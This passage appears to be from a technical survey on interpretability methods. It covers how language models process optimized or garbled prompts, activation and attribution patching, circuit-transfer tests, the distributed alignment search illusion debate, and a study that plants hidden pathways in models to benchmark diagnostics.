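AutoPrompt's strings were also far less predictable than the human prompts. On OPT-350m, their average perplexity was 40,900, compared with 600 for the human ones, though their accuracy was higher (43.4% against 29.5%). Rare tokens may explain some of the low overlap, since the study did not include rare natural text as a control.

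Kervadec and colleagues also examined whether pairs of prompts with higher overlap gave the same answer more often. The table shows the correlation between overlap and answer agreement.

| Pairs of prompts | OPT-350m | OPT-1.3b |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| AutoPrompt and AutoPrompt | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Human and AutoPrompt | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Overlap predicts agreement fairly well between prompts of the same type, but hardly at all between human prompts and those from AutoPrompt. The model may be using different mechanisms to reach the same answers for the two types. Or overlap between types, which is always low, may vary too little to predict anything.

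The most direct evidence of a difference comes from individual neurons. Kervadec and colleagues looked for neurons that were often active for one type of prompt, rarely active for the others, and influential on the model's top prediction, judging by the gradient. On OPT-350m, they found 14 neurons typical of human prompts and four typical of AutoPrompt. The human-prompt neurons responded mostly to ordinary words such as "noticed" and "really", while the AutoPrompt neurons often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". They do not know how neurons for code would help a model name a continent. On OPT-1.3b, the neurons typical of AutoPrompt responded to more ordinary words, and the overlap between prompt types tended to be higher. They suggest that the difference might shrink as models grow.

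### The case that garbled prompts are partly meaningful

Later research gives reasons to doubt that garbled prompts depend on a separate pathway. One reason is that they can work on models other than the one for which they were optimized. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that lead a model to give the same range of answers as a natural prompt. They measured the mismatch as

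KL = average of [log P(answer | natural prompt) − log P(answer | garbled prompt)]

over answers sampled from the natural prompt. It is zero if both prompts give every answer the same probability. For "Describe the star formation process", a string ending in "of stars efect" had a mismatch of 4.4, while a fluent paraphrase by GPT-4 had one of 16.3.

The researchers then gave 100 garbled prompts optimized on the chat model Vicuna-7B to 13 other models. On 12 of them, more than half of the responses received the top rating for answering the original prompt. If the garbled prompts depended only on quirks in Vicuna's connections, they should rarely work on other models. But the search had started from GPT-4's guesses at the original prompts, and the garbled prompts often kept recognizable words, which could account for much of the transfer.

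*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* tests whether its garbled passages work only because they retain words from the original text. It compares them with the original words shuffled and mixed with special characters. Models not used in the search averaged 80% accuracy on one set of questions with the garbled passages and 54% with the shuffled ones. On mathematical word problems, the averages were 54% and 27%. The retained words therefore explain much of the performance, but not all of it. Results were much worse when the search could not use the original words.

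The same study found that removing an original word from a garbled passage usually changed the model's final state more than removing a noise token did. The state also moved closer to the one for the natural passage as the model read the question that followed. Both results suggest that the model extracts familiar content from the noise, but they don't show which units are responsible.

Carraz Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Evil twins are not that evil* by editing the prompts. The team included all three researchers from the earlier OPT study. They optimized ten-token prompts to produce specific continuations on six models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the main experiment, on Pythia-6.9B, they could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. Many of the remaining tokens were fillers, replaceable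 with unrelated ones. Others were keywords with only a few workable substitutes, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token was crucial and usually led naturally into the first word of the continuation, even though most neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occur together in the training data.

Natural prompts responded similarly to the same edits, tolerating the loss of 61% of their tokens on average and depending heavily on the last one. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that garbled prompts work because of how language models process text in general. Their experiments changed the input and observed the output, so they do not contradict the low overlap inside the OPT models. Filler tokens might activate many additional neurons while a few keywords and the last token produce the answer. But the neurons that Kervadec and colleagues singled out had large gradients, which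 suggests that at least some of the unusual activity matters.

The results also concern different kinds of garbled prompt. The searches in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* started from the words of a natural passage, unlike AutoPrompt's, so we expect models to rely more on ordinary language processing to process the resulting strings.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, optimized prompts on 17 open models and trained linear classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish these prompts from natural ones with the same function. The classifiers were highly accurate even when they used only a few components of a layer's activation vector. The researchers then set the most distinctive components to zero and recorded how the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. In most layers, the effect was about as large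 for natural prompts as for optimized ones, although the researchers had expected it to be larger for optimized prompts.

This result weakens the case for a separate pathway, because the components that best identify optimized prompts are not especially important for processing them. But the test is limited because the study chose components by the raw difference between their average activations on the two kinds of prompt, which favours components with large values. These may include massive activations, whose removal would disrupt the model on any prompt. The study also does not repeat the overlap measurement, so it does not show whether overlap between human and machine-generated prompts keeps increasing with model size.

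### Why overlapping activity is not overlapping causes

Irrelevant units can make the overlap misleading, even in the toy network. Suppose its layer also has idle units, whose outputs have no effect on later layers. Ten of them respond when h3 exceeds 0.5, and another ten respond to every input. The table gives the overlap of A with N and of B with N.

| Units in the layer | A and N | B and N |
|---|---|---|
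| h1 unit and gap unit only | 1 | 0 |
| With ten idle units for h3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| With ten idle units that are always active | 1 | 0.83 |
| With all 20 idle units | 0.52 | 0.83 |

If the comparison includes all 20 idle units, B appears more similar to N than A does, although only A shares N's mechanism. The yardsticks would reduce this problem by showing that some units are active on every input, but they would not show which of the other active units affect the output.

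Overlap can also be high when the few units that differ are decisive. For example, the fooling circuit could be added to a layer in which 200 other units are active on both a natural image and a visualization. The natural image would also activate C, and the visualization would also activate B. The overlap would be 200/202, or 0.99, even though B and C alone determine what the deceptive unit does. Overlap could miss silent units in the same way.

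Even if a synthesized input and a natural one activate the same units, the network may process them by different mechanisms. A unit's influence depends on its connections and on the state of the units it feeds into. If a later unit is far below its threshold on one input and above it on the other, the same upstream activity will affect the output in only one case.

Low overlap does not necessarily mean that an input is unnatural, either. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares two situations in which language models start to repeat themselves. Many attention heads across the network become active early when the text is ordinary, but only a few do when the prompt gives a series of examples to imitate. The output is similar, but the activity suggests different processes. A synthesized prompt that makes a model repeat itself might closely match one of these patterns and still have a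 low average overlap with a reference set that mixes them. It therefore helps to measure overlap with the most similar natural inputs as well as the average overlap.

Finding out whether shared units matter requires intervening on them. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with "Jabberwocky" sentences, which combine invented words with regular grammar. It disables the 1% of neurons most important for judging English grammar and measures the change in accuracy on Jabberwocky. The results suggest that English and Jabberwocky share many of the neurons that causally matter for these judgments, contrary to one of the paper's hypotheses, which predicted little overlap and therefore little effect.

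## How can attribution and patching show whether two inputs use the same mechanism?

Activation overlap can mislead because a unit may be active without affecting the output. *Activation patching* measures this effect directly by changing one part of a network's internal state and recording how the output changes. Repeating this for every part gives a list of effects for each input, and two inputs that use the same mechanism should have similar lists.

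### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The experiment also needs a contrasting prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt. During the second run, the program replaces the output of one component, such as the MLP in one layer, with that component's saved output, and the later layers compute as usual. The researcher compares the result with an unpatched run, then repeats the process for the next component.

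Let M be the quantity of interest, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If a is the component's normal activation and a′ the saved one, the patch changes the activation by δ = a′ − a, and its effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

If the logit difference is 4 without the patch and 1 with it, the effect is −3. If a synthesized input targets a neuron instead of an output, M is that neuron's activation, and only components before that neuron can have an effect.

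Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Using the Louvre prompt locates the components that process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate those that represent the language of the text.

The direction of the patch also affects which components it reveals. Noising copies activations from the contrasting prompt into the original run and shows which components the effect needs. Denoising copies activations from the original run into the contrasting one and shows which components are enough to restore the effect. If an output needs two components together, patching them one at a time reveals both with noising and neither with denoising. The reverse is true if either component is enough by itself.

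When researchers disable an important attention head in a real model, a backup head may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss. This could distort a comparison between inputs. A head might do the same work on a natural prompt and a synthesized one, yet disabling it could have a small measured effect on the natural prompt, where a backup takes over, and a large effect on the synthesized prompt, which fails to activate the backup.

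### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run for every component or connection. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that is popular in this research, has 32,491 connections, according to Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one gradient computation. The estimate is the activation difference times the gradient:

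Δ̂ = δ · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes with small changes to the activation. The estimate assumes that this rate stays the same over the whole patch. The exact effect also has higher-order terms,

Δ = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes most of the error to the quadratic term. That term grows with the square of the patch's size, so the estimates may be worse for synthesized inputs, whose activations can be far from those of any contrasting input.

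The toy network shows how large the errors can be. Its output is ReLU(h1) + 5 · ReLU(h2 − h1 − 1.5). Suppose the contrasting input has the state (0, 0, 0), and we patch one number at a time.

| Input | Patched number | Exact effect | Attribution estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (2, 2, 0) | h1 | +0.5 | −2 |
| N (2, 2, 0) | h2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (−0.95, 0.95, 0) | h1 | −2 | −4.75 |
| B (−0.95, 0.95, 0) | h2 | −2 | −4.75 |

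For N, the gap unit is off and its gradient is zero, so the estimate includes only the loss of 2 from the h1 unit. The actual patch produces the state (0, 2, 0), which turns the gap unit on and adds 2.5. The exact effect is also misleading, since no natural input is likely to produce that state. For B, the gap unit contributes only 2 and cannot fall below zero, but the estimate extends its slope past that point. A has the same effects as N, and patching its h3 changes nothing.

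The same problem arises when a unit is saturated, meaning that its output barely changes with its input. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and saturate at both ends, where the gradient is almost zero even if a full patch would change the weight a lot. *AtP* (2024) found many heads whose effects attribution patching missed for this reason. Its correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and approximates only the rest of the network.

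Hanna and colleagues instead average the gradient over five points, interpolated between the embeddings of the contrasting prompt and the original. The toy example interpolates between activations inside the network. Averaging the gradient at h1 = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 changes the estimate for N's h1 from −2 to 0. With many more points, the estimate approaches the exact value of +0.5.

In real models, the plain estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and exact effects (R² = 0.27). But the error may be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it. A sensible approach is to estimate all the effects, then patch the components that seem to distinguish the synthesized input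 from natural ones. A few components with estimates near zero should also be patched, since that group would include silent and saturated units.

### From effects to circuits

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that accounts for an output. In most studies of language models, the components (nodes) are attention heads and MLPs. A connection (edge) runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. To find a circuit, a researcher can score every edge by patching or attribution and keep those with the largest effects. ACDC instead tests edges one by one and drops those whose removal hardly changes the output.

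The researcher then checks whether the circuit is sufficient. The model runs on the original prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the contrasting prompt. Hanna and colleagues define the circuit's *faithfulness* as

F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the value of M in this test, b its value when the full model processes the original prompt, and b′ its value on the contrasting prompt. If b is 4, b′ is 0 and m is 3.4, the faithfulness is 0.85. A score near 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full effect.

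### Three ways to compare two inputs

One way to compare the two circuits is to measure their overlap, usually as the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them. This measure ignores how much each edge matters. It also depends on circuit size, because a circuit of 40 edges and one of 80 can't have an overlap above 0.5.

Another option is to compare *effect vectors*, which list the effects of all components on each input. With e and f for the two vectors, their cosine is

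cos(e, f) = (e · f) / (‖e‖ · ‖f‖)

For example, if four components have effects of (4, 1, 0, 0) on one input and (3, 0, 2, 0) on another, the cosine similarity is 0.81. If each circuit consists of the components with non-zero effects, the two circuits share one component out of three, an overlap of 0.33. The cosine is higher because the shared component has the largest effect on both inputs.

A rank correlation of the effects is less useful, because most components hardly matter and their order is largely noise. For example, when Hanna and colleagues compared ways of estimating effects, the plain estimates came closer to exact patching's ranking of all the edges, but the averaged gradients often led to more faithful circuits.

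The *transfer test* requires a circuit only for the natural inputs. The researcher runs the synthesized input, keeping its activations inside this circuit and replacing all others with those from a contrasting input. If the synthesized input loses its effect, it must depend on something outside the natural circuit. The reverse test keeps only the synthesized input's circuit and runs natural inputs through it.

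In the toy example, switching off the h1 unit reduces the outputs of N and A by 2 each and leaves B's unchanged. Switching off the gap unit reduces only B's output, also by 2. The table gives the resulting comparisons.

| Comparison | A with N | B with N |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits | 1 | 0 |
| Cosine of effect vectors | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only N's circuit intact | 2 | 0 |

All three separate B from A, which the distances could not do. Switching off the idle units has no effect, so they make no difference here, although they spoiled activation overlap. They do affect the rank correlation between N and B, which is −1 for the two working units alone and −0.05 with the 20 idle units included.

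The comparison must still be fine enough to separate the two units. If both belong to one MLP and the researcher patches the whole MLP, N and B appear to have the same one-component circuit. Patching the three numbers of the state also fails to separate the units. The attribution estimates above give a cosine of 0.71 between N and B, and the exact effects give −0.71, but neither value shows which unit produced the output. A study that treats each MLP as one node could miss a hidden pathway made of a few neurons for the same reason.

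### How much circuits differ between natural inputs

Two circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, so the comparison needs a baseline for how much circuits differ between natural inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured such a baseline on five Pythia models. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. They used ACDC to extract circuits from sequences of common tokens and sequences of rarer ones, and repeated each extraction with three different samples.

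In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different token frequencies had an average edge overlap of 0.37. Circuits extracted from separate samples with the same token frequency overlapped by only 0.39, so the low overlap between frequencies does not by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The model has many redundant routes, and small differences between samples can determine which of them ACDC keeps.

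Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in the circuit for only one type of sample, added them to the core that all the circuits shared, and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 0.756 on the type of sample that the edges came from and 0.733 on the others, so the edges were hardly specialized. The same test would work for a synthesized input. If the edges found only in its circuit raise accuracy on natural inputs just as much, they are not evidence of a separate mechanism.

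Researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules to check that their methods could detect a real difference. One token at the start of the prompt told the model either to copy an answer from the prompt or to recall one from a memorized table. Disabling components in six models confirmed that they used different parts of the network for each rule. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 between circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule contributed nothing to the other.

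Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found more variation within natural tasks. They compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across three models and four tasks, including addition and working out which object is in which box. The variants of a task differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. The table compares their results with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

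| Pairs of circuits | Edge overlap | Do they transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, same token frequency (Bayat Makou and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B) | 0.39 | Yes |
| Copying, different token frequency (same model) | 0.37 | Mostly |
| Copying rule and memorized table (small transformers) | 0.21 | No |
| 43 variant pairs (Rai and colleagues) | 0.54 | Both ways |
| 86 variant pairs | 0.55 | One way |
| 7 variant pairs | 0.45 | Neither way |

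No single overlap cut-off fits these results. Circuits with an overlap of 0.37 mostly transferred in one study, while circuits with a median overlap of 0.45 failed in the other. In Rai and colleagues' study, overlap did not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from those that transferred only one way.

Hanna and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing circuits for different tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap correlated at 0.86 with how well the circuits transferred, but this came largely from pairs with very high or very low overlap. Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show that transfer is better in one direction than the other. The circuits for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only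 0.2 on the category task.

One-way transfer is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that one mechanism includes the other or only that one circuit is larger. The category circuit was much larger than the others and worked moderately well on several unrelated tasks. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer tokens were also larger and reached 92% accuracy on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens reached 72% on rarer ones. If a large natural circuit supports a synthesized input, the test is worth repeating with a smaller circuit.

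### When the transfer test misleads

A circuit can transfer for an artificial reason. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". The accepted explanation was that the circuit suppresses any name that occurs twice, which leaves the other one. Nainani and colleagues added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the sentence, so that both names occurred twice and this procedure should have failed.

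The full model still preferred "Mary", with a logit difference of 2.1, and the isolated circuit preferred it more strongly, with 2.7. When "Mary" occurred three times, the differences were 1.2 for the model and 3.2 for the circuit. The circuit scored higher because the test disabled everything outside it, including the paths that would have carried information about the repetition of "Mary" to the relevant heads. Those heads could detect only the repetition of "John", so they always suppressed the wrong answer.

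When Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit on the altered sentences, they found all the original components and 92% edge overlap, so the model had reused most of the original circuit. That circuit's high score was not evidence of this reuse. A score well above 1 should count as a discrepancy, and so should a difference between how the heads behave in the isolated circuit and in the full model.

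Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges intact if the circuit contains any one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflated the results. In Pythia-1.4B, the core shared by all circuits scored 85 percentage points higher in accuracy than when only its own edges were intact. A synthesized input that uses the usual heads through unusual connections could pass this looser test, even though its mechanism is different by the definition used here.

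The reference set can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts about objects in boxes and extracted a single circuit for Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box prompts. Circuits extracted from one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other, so the mixed circuit probably combined two mechanisms. A synthesized input could pass by using either mechanism, or by combining parts of both in a way that no natural input does. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping natural inputs by their attribution scores before extracting circuits. A synthesized input could then be compared with each group separately.

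Even a good circuit may fail on individual natural prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the circuit for sentences about John and Mary was faithful on average but not on many single prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Extracting a separate circuit for each prompt does not remove the variation, according to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026). On one prompt, a measure of unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with more edges. One suspected cause is that the measure's denominator becomes very small when the contrasting prompt has almost the same effect as the original.

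A low score for one synthesized prompt is therefore weak evidence. It is better to synthesize many prompts for the same target and compare their scores with the full range of scores for individual natural prompts. The low end of that range matters most, and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) recommends examining the inputs on which a circuit performs worst as well as its average performance. If a few natural prompts score as low as the synthesized ones, both groups may use the same rare mechanism.

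### Choosing a contrast for a meaningless string

A researcher can usually change one fact in a natural prompt and keep everything else the same. This is harder with a string such as AutoPrompt's "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which follows a place name. Changing the place name is a good way to study how the model processes the place. But patching will miss components that respond only to the string, because the string is the same in both runs, and those components may be the unusual part of the mechanism.

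Replacing the string with random tokens would reveal those components, but also any that only respond to the change in vocabulary. Bayat Makou and colleagues limited this problem in their copying task by drawing the replacement tokens from the same frequency range. For a synthesized string, one could also change only the tokens that its effect depends on. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues found that these are often a few keywords and the last token.

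Instead of using a contrasting prompt, a researcher can replace activations with zero or with their average over a reference set. If the same average is used for both synthesized and natural inputs, a difference between their effects cannot come from different contrasts. But either replacement may put the network in a state that it never normally enters.

The choice of replacement activations can change the result. In the copying study, edges specific to one token frequency had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own type of sample when the replacement activations came from a contrasting prompt. The advantage was not significant with zeros or averages, although zeros also left the larger models' circuits nearly useless. A difference between synthesized and natural inputs is more convincing if it appears with several kinds of replacement.

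Prompts of different lengths are also hard to compare, because the fifth token of a garbled string has no obvious equivalent in a natural sentence. One solution, used by Bayat Makou and colleagues, is to treat each edge as a single unit across all positions. The comparison then can't show whether the network uses the same edge at different positions in the two prompts.

### Attribution graphs

Some recent studies use latents as nodes instead of whole heads and MLPs. They replace each MLP with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input. An *attribution graph* then shows how strongly the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Such a graph could separate two pathways that run through the same MLP.

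*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) builds such graphs for reworded versions of the same prompt. It divides the nodes into a core whose activations stay stable and a remainder whose activations vary. One could check whether a synthesized input uses the core that natural versions share, which would be a fairer test than expecting the whole graph to match.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compares graphs for different targets on the same prompts. The targets are linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a layer's activations. Even for truthfulness and reasoning, the two most closely related concepts in the study, the graphs shared only a small minority of their latents, and the overlap depended on which layers were compared. Graphs for a synthesized and a natural input should therefore have the same target at the same layer.

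Like other dictionaries, transcoders can be inaccurate on synthesized inputs. If a transcoder reconstructs the MLP's output poorly, the graph will leave out part of the computation, which may be the unusual part.

### Evidence from synthesized inputs

No published study of language models appears to have extracted circuits for synthesized and natural inputs with the same effect and tested whether the circuits transfer between them. Kervadec and colleagues suggested that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit". They based this on which neurons were active and had large gradients, and did not test a circuit by patching.

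In the closest causal comparison, Melamed and colleagues zeroed the components that best distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones. This had similar effects on both kinds of prompt in most layers. Those components did matter, since removing random ones changed the predictions much less. But similar effects do not show that both kinds of prompt use the same mechanism, because zeroing the same components can disrupt a different computation in each.

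They also compared what the model would predict if it stopped at each layer. In the chat-tuned models, the predictions for an optimized prompt and its natural counterpart were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start patching. The divergence could reflect a different mechanism, or the same one working on less familiar tokens.

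Research from 2025 also found that optimized suffixes take an unusually large share of a model's attention. The suffix could be sending a stronger signal than usual through the connections natural prompts use, or it could be using connections that natural prompts don't. A transfer test with the natural circuit could help distinguish these explanations.

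## Which diagnostics find a hidden mechanism that researchers have planted?

Researchers don't know the true mechanism in an ordinary network, so they can't check whether a diagnostic has detected a change of mechanism. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in language models, so they could check by switching the pathways off and seeing which results changed. Their experiment grew out of a dispute over whether successful edits to a model's activations reveal the mechanism it normally uses.

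### Distributed alignment search

Activation patching usually replaces the whole output of a component. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) makes a smaller change. It looks for a direction in activation space that carries one piece of information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The program takes two prompts that differ only in this respect, a source and a target, with activations h_s and h_t. It then moves the target's activation along a trial direction v, a vector of length 1, until it is as far along v as the source's activation is:

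h_new = h_t + (v · h_s − v · h_t) · v

Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The program uses gradients to adjust v, but not the model's weights, so that the model gives the source's answer on as many target prompts as possible. Researchers then measure the *interchange accuracy*, the share of new prompt pairs on which the answer switches. If this accuracy is high, they often conclude that the model stores the information along v.

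Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can go wrong. They used a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 2 · h2 + h3

The output always equals x, and h3 carries the signal. The value of h1 varies with x but has no effect on the output. The value of h2 would affect the output, but it is zero for every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

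If the target has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, patching h3 gives the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1) and also an output of 5. This second patch appears to show where the network stores x, but it writes part of the difference in h1 between the two inputs into h2. Most of the output then comes from h2, which contributes nothing on natural inputs.

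Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as one where John hands a drink to Mary. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which of the two names came first. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7% on average. But replacing the MLP's entire activation with the source's increased the difference by 8%, so the MLP as a whole did not seem to carry this information.

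The MLP's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the output, the reduction in the logit difference fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Most of the reduction had therefore depended on a part with no effect of its own, like h1 in the small network. For a direction in the residual stream, the same test lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because all information passing from earlier to later layers at a token must go through it.

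### The dispute over illusory directions

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP direction an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term and argued that the removal test could also reject correct directions. They applied the test to h3 in the three-unit network. Part of the h3 direction overlaps with changes that cancel out in the output, such as raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1. They calculated that, with this part removed, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 would produce only 20% of the intended change, giving an output of 1.8.

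This calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction, which Wu and colleagues left at 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, because they patch along the whole line it spans. The output is then 5, and h3 passes the test. However, the illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this hidden layer can affect a single output number. The small network therefore cannot show whether the removal test separates correct directions from illusory ones.

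Wu and colleagues also object, more generally, that natural activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a correct direction may include some of this variation. If a direction loses some of its effect when this variation is removed, that does not prove the direction was illusory.

Wu and colleagues also questioned whether the GPT-2 result was a success. The MLP direction switched the answer on only 4.2% of pairs, compared with about 75% for the residual stream direction. They point out that a patch could halve the logit difference by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, which would hardly matter. The actual effect was larger. The average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an effect is substantial for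 one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues criticize a second experiment more strongly. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for a landmark, and they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction may simply make the model produce a particular answer, and that a claim about how the model stores facts needs many training examples and separate test examples.

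Both sides agree that an edited activation can affect the output through connections that natural inputs hardly use, but they disagree about how to recognize these cases and how common they are. Makelov and colleagues still found effective directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions are common and need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. But without a known mechanism, neither side could measure how often its test was right.

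### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured the distance between natural and edited activations not only for DAS but also for sparse autoencoder reconstructions and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of activations. With all three methods, edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from one another. This divergence is often harmless, so it does not invalidate the methods. To show how it can be harmful, they built a small layer with four inputs and three ReLU units. A positive total means that the network assigns the state to the positive class.

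| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Positive class, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative class, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative case 1 after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative case 2 after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference turns both negative cases positive. In case 2, this patch activates unit 1, which is also active in a natural positive case. In case 1, it activates unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Both patched states are the same distance (0.87) from the nearest natural state, so nearest-neighbour distance can't show which one used the hidden pathway.

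A pathway can also stay hidden in one context and affect the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, whose score rises with a context value. At a context value of zero, the patched case 1 looks like an ordinary member of the positive class. At 0.9, unit 3 pushes it into the third class, which none of the natural states would enter. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and recommend testing interventions in several contexts.

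Grant and colleagues also trained DAS with a penalty for moving activations away from the average natural state with the same intended values. In a test on a Llama-family language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. But the penalty applies to harmless and harmful divergence alike, and they say that reducing distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They leave a general method for classifying harmful divergence to future research.

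### How Liu and Chen planted the pathways

Liu and Chen added pathways to GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters. In each of their two tasks, the model chooses between two next words. In the agreement task, it completes phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it completes phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

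Each intervention replaces the residual stream at one token and layer. The planted pathway lies two or four layers later, where it reads the input to an MLP at the last token. Each of its 24 units computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the MLP's normalized input, u is a fixed direction, and b is the threshold that keeps the unit silent on every benchmark prompt, so the model's answers to those prompts stay the same. For half the units, u is a direction in which natural inputs vary a lot, so an intervention can activate them by exaggerating ordinary variation. For the other half, u is a direction in which natural inputs hardly vary.

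Liu and Chen built four families of pathways that differ in how the units affect the model:

- *Silent* pathways are new units that write directly to the residual stream.
- *Hijack* pathways send extra input to one existing MLP neuron that has a strong influence on the answer.
- *Distributed* pathways spread the extra input over 64 such neurons.
- *In-range* pathways spread it over 128 neurons and prevent each one from leaving its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

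The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions across all the models and settings. Some patched the full activation, and others added mean differences or used DAS, often with exaggerated strength. To find out which results depended on a planted pathway, the researchers repeated each intervention with the pathway switched off. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the source prompt's answer. A success is a *wrong-mechanism success* if this answer flips when the pathway is off.

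This label is exact for the planted pathway but does not cover hidden pathways that were already in the model, so an intervention that used one of those would count as a genuine success.

### The clamping test

Liu and Chen propose a diagnostic called *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), which tests whether an answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. HPC first records the range of each MLP neuron in those layers on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values. It then repeats the intervention and moves any value outside this range to the nearest limit, working layer by layer so that later layers receive the corrected values.

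Let D be the logit difference between the two answers after the intervention, D_c the difference with clamping, and s the sign of D. The score is

HPC = max(0, s · (D − D_c)) / m

where m is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. Suppose an intervention gives D = 3, clamping changes this to −1, and m is 2. The score is then 4/2 = 2, which means that the unusual activity contributed twice a typical natural margin. If clamping changes nothing, the score is zero.

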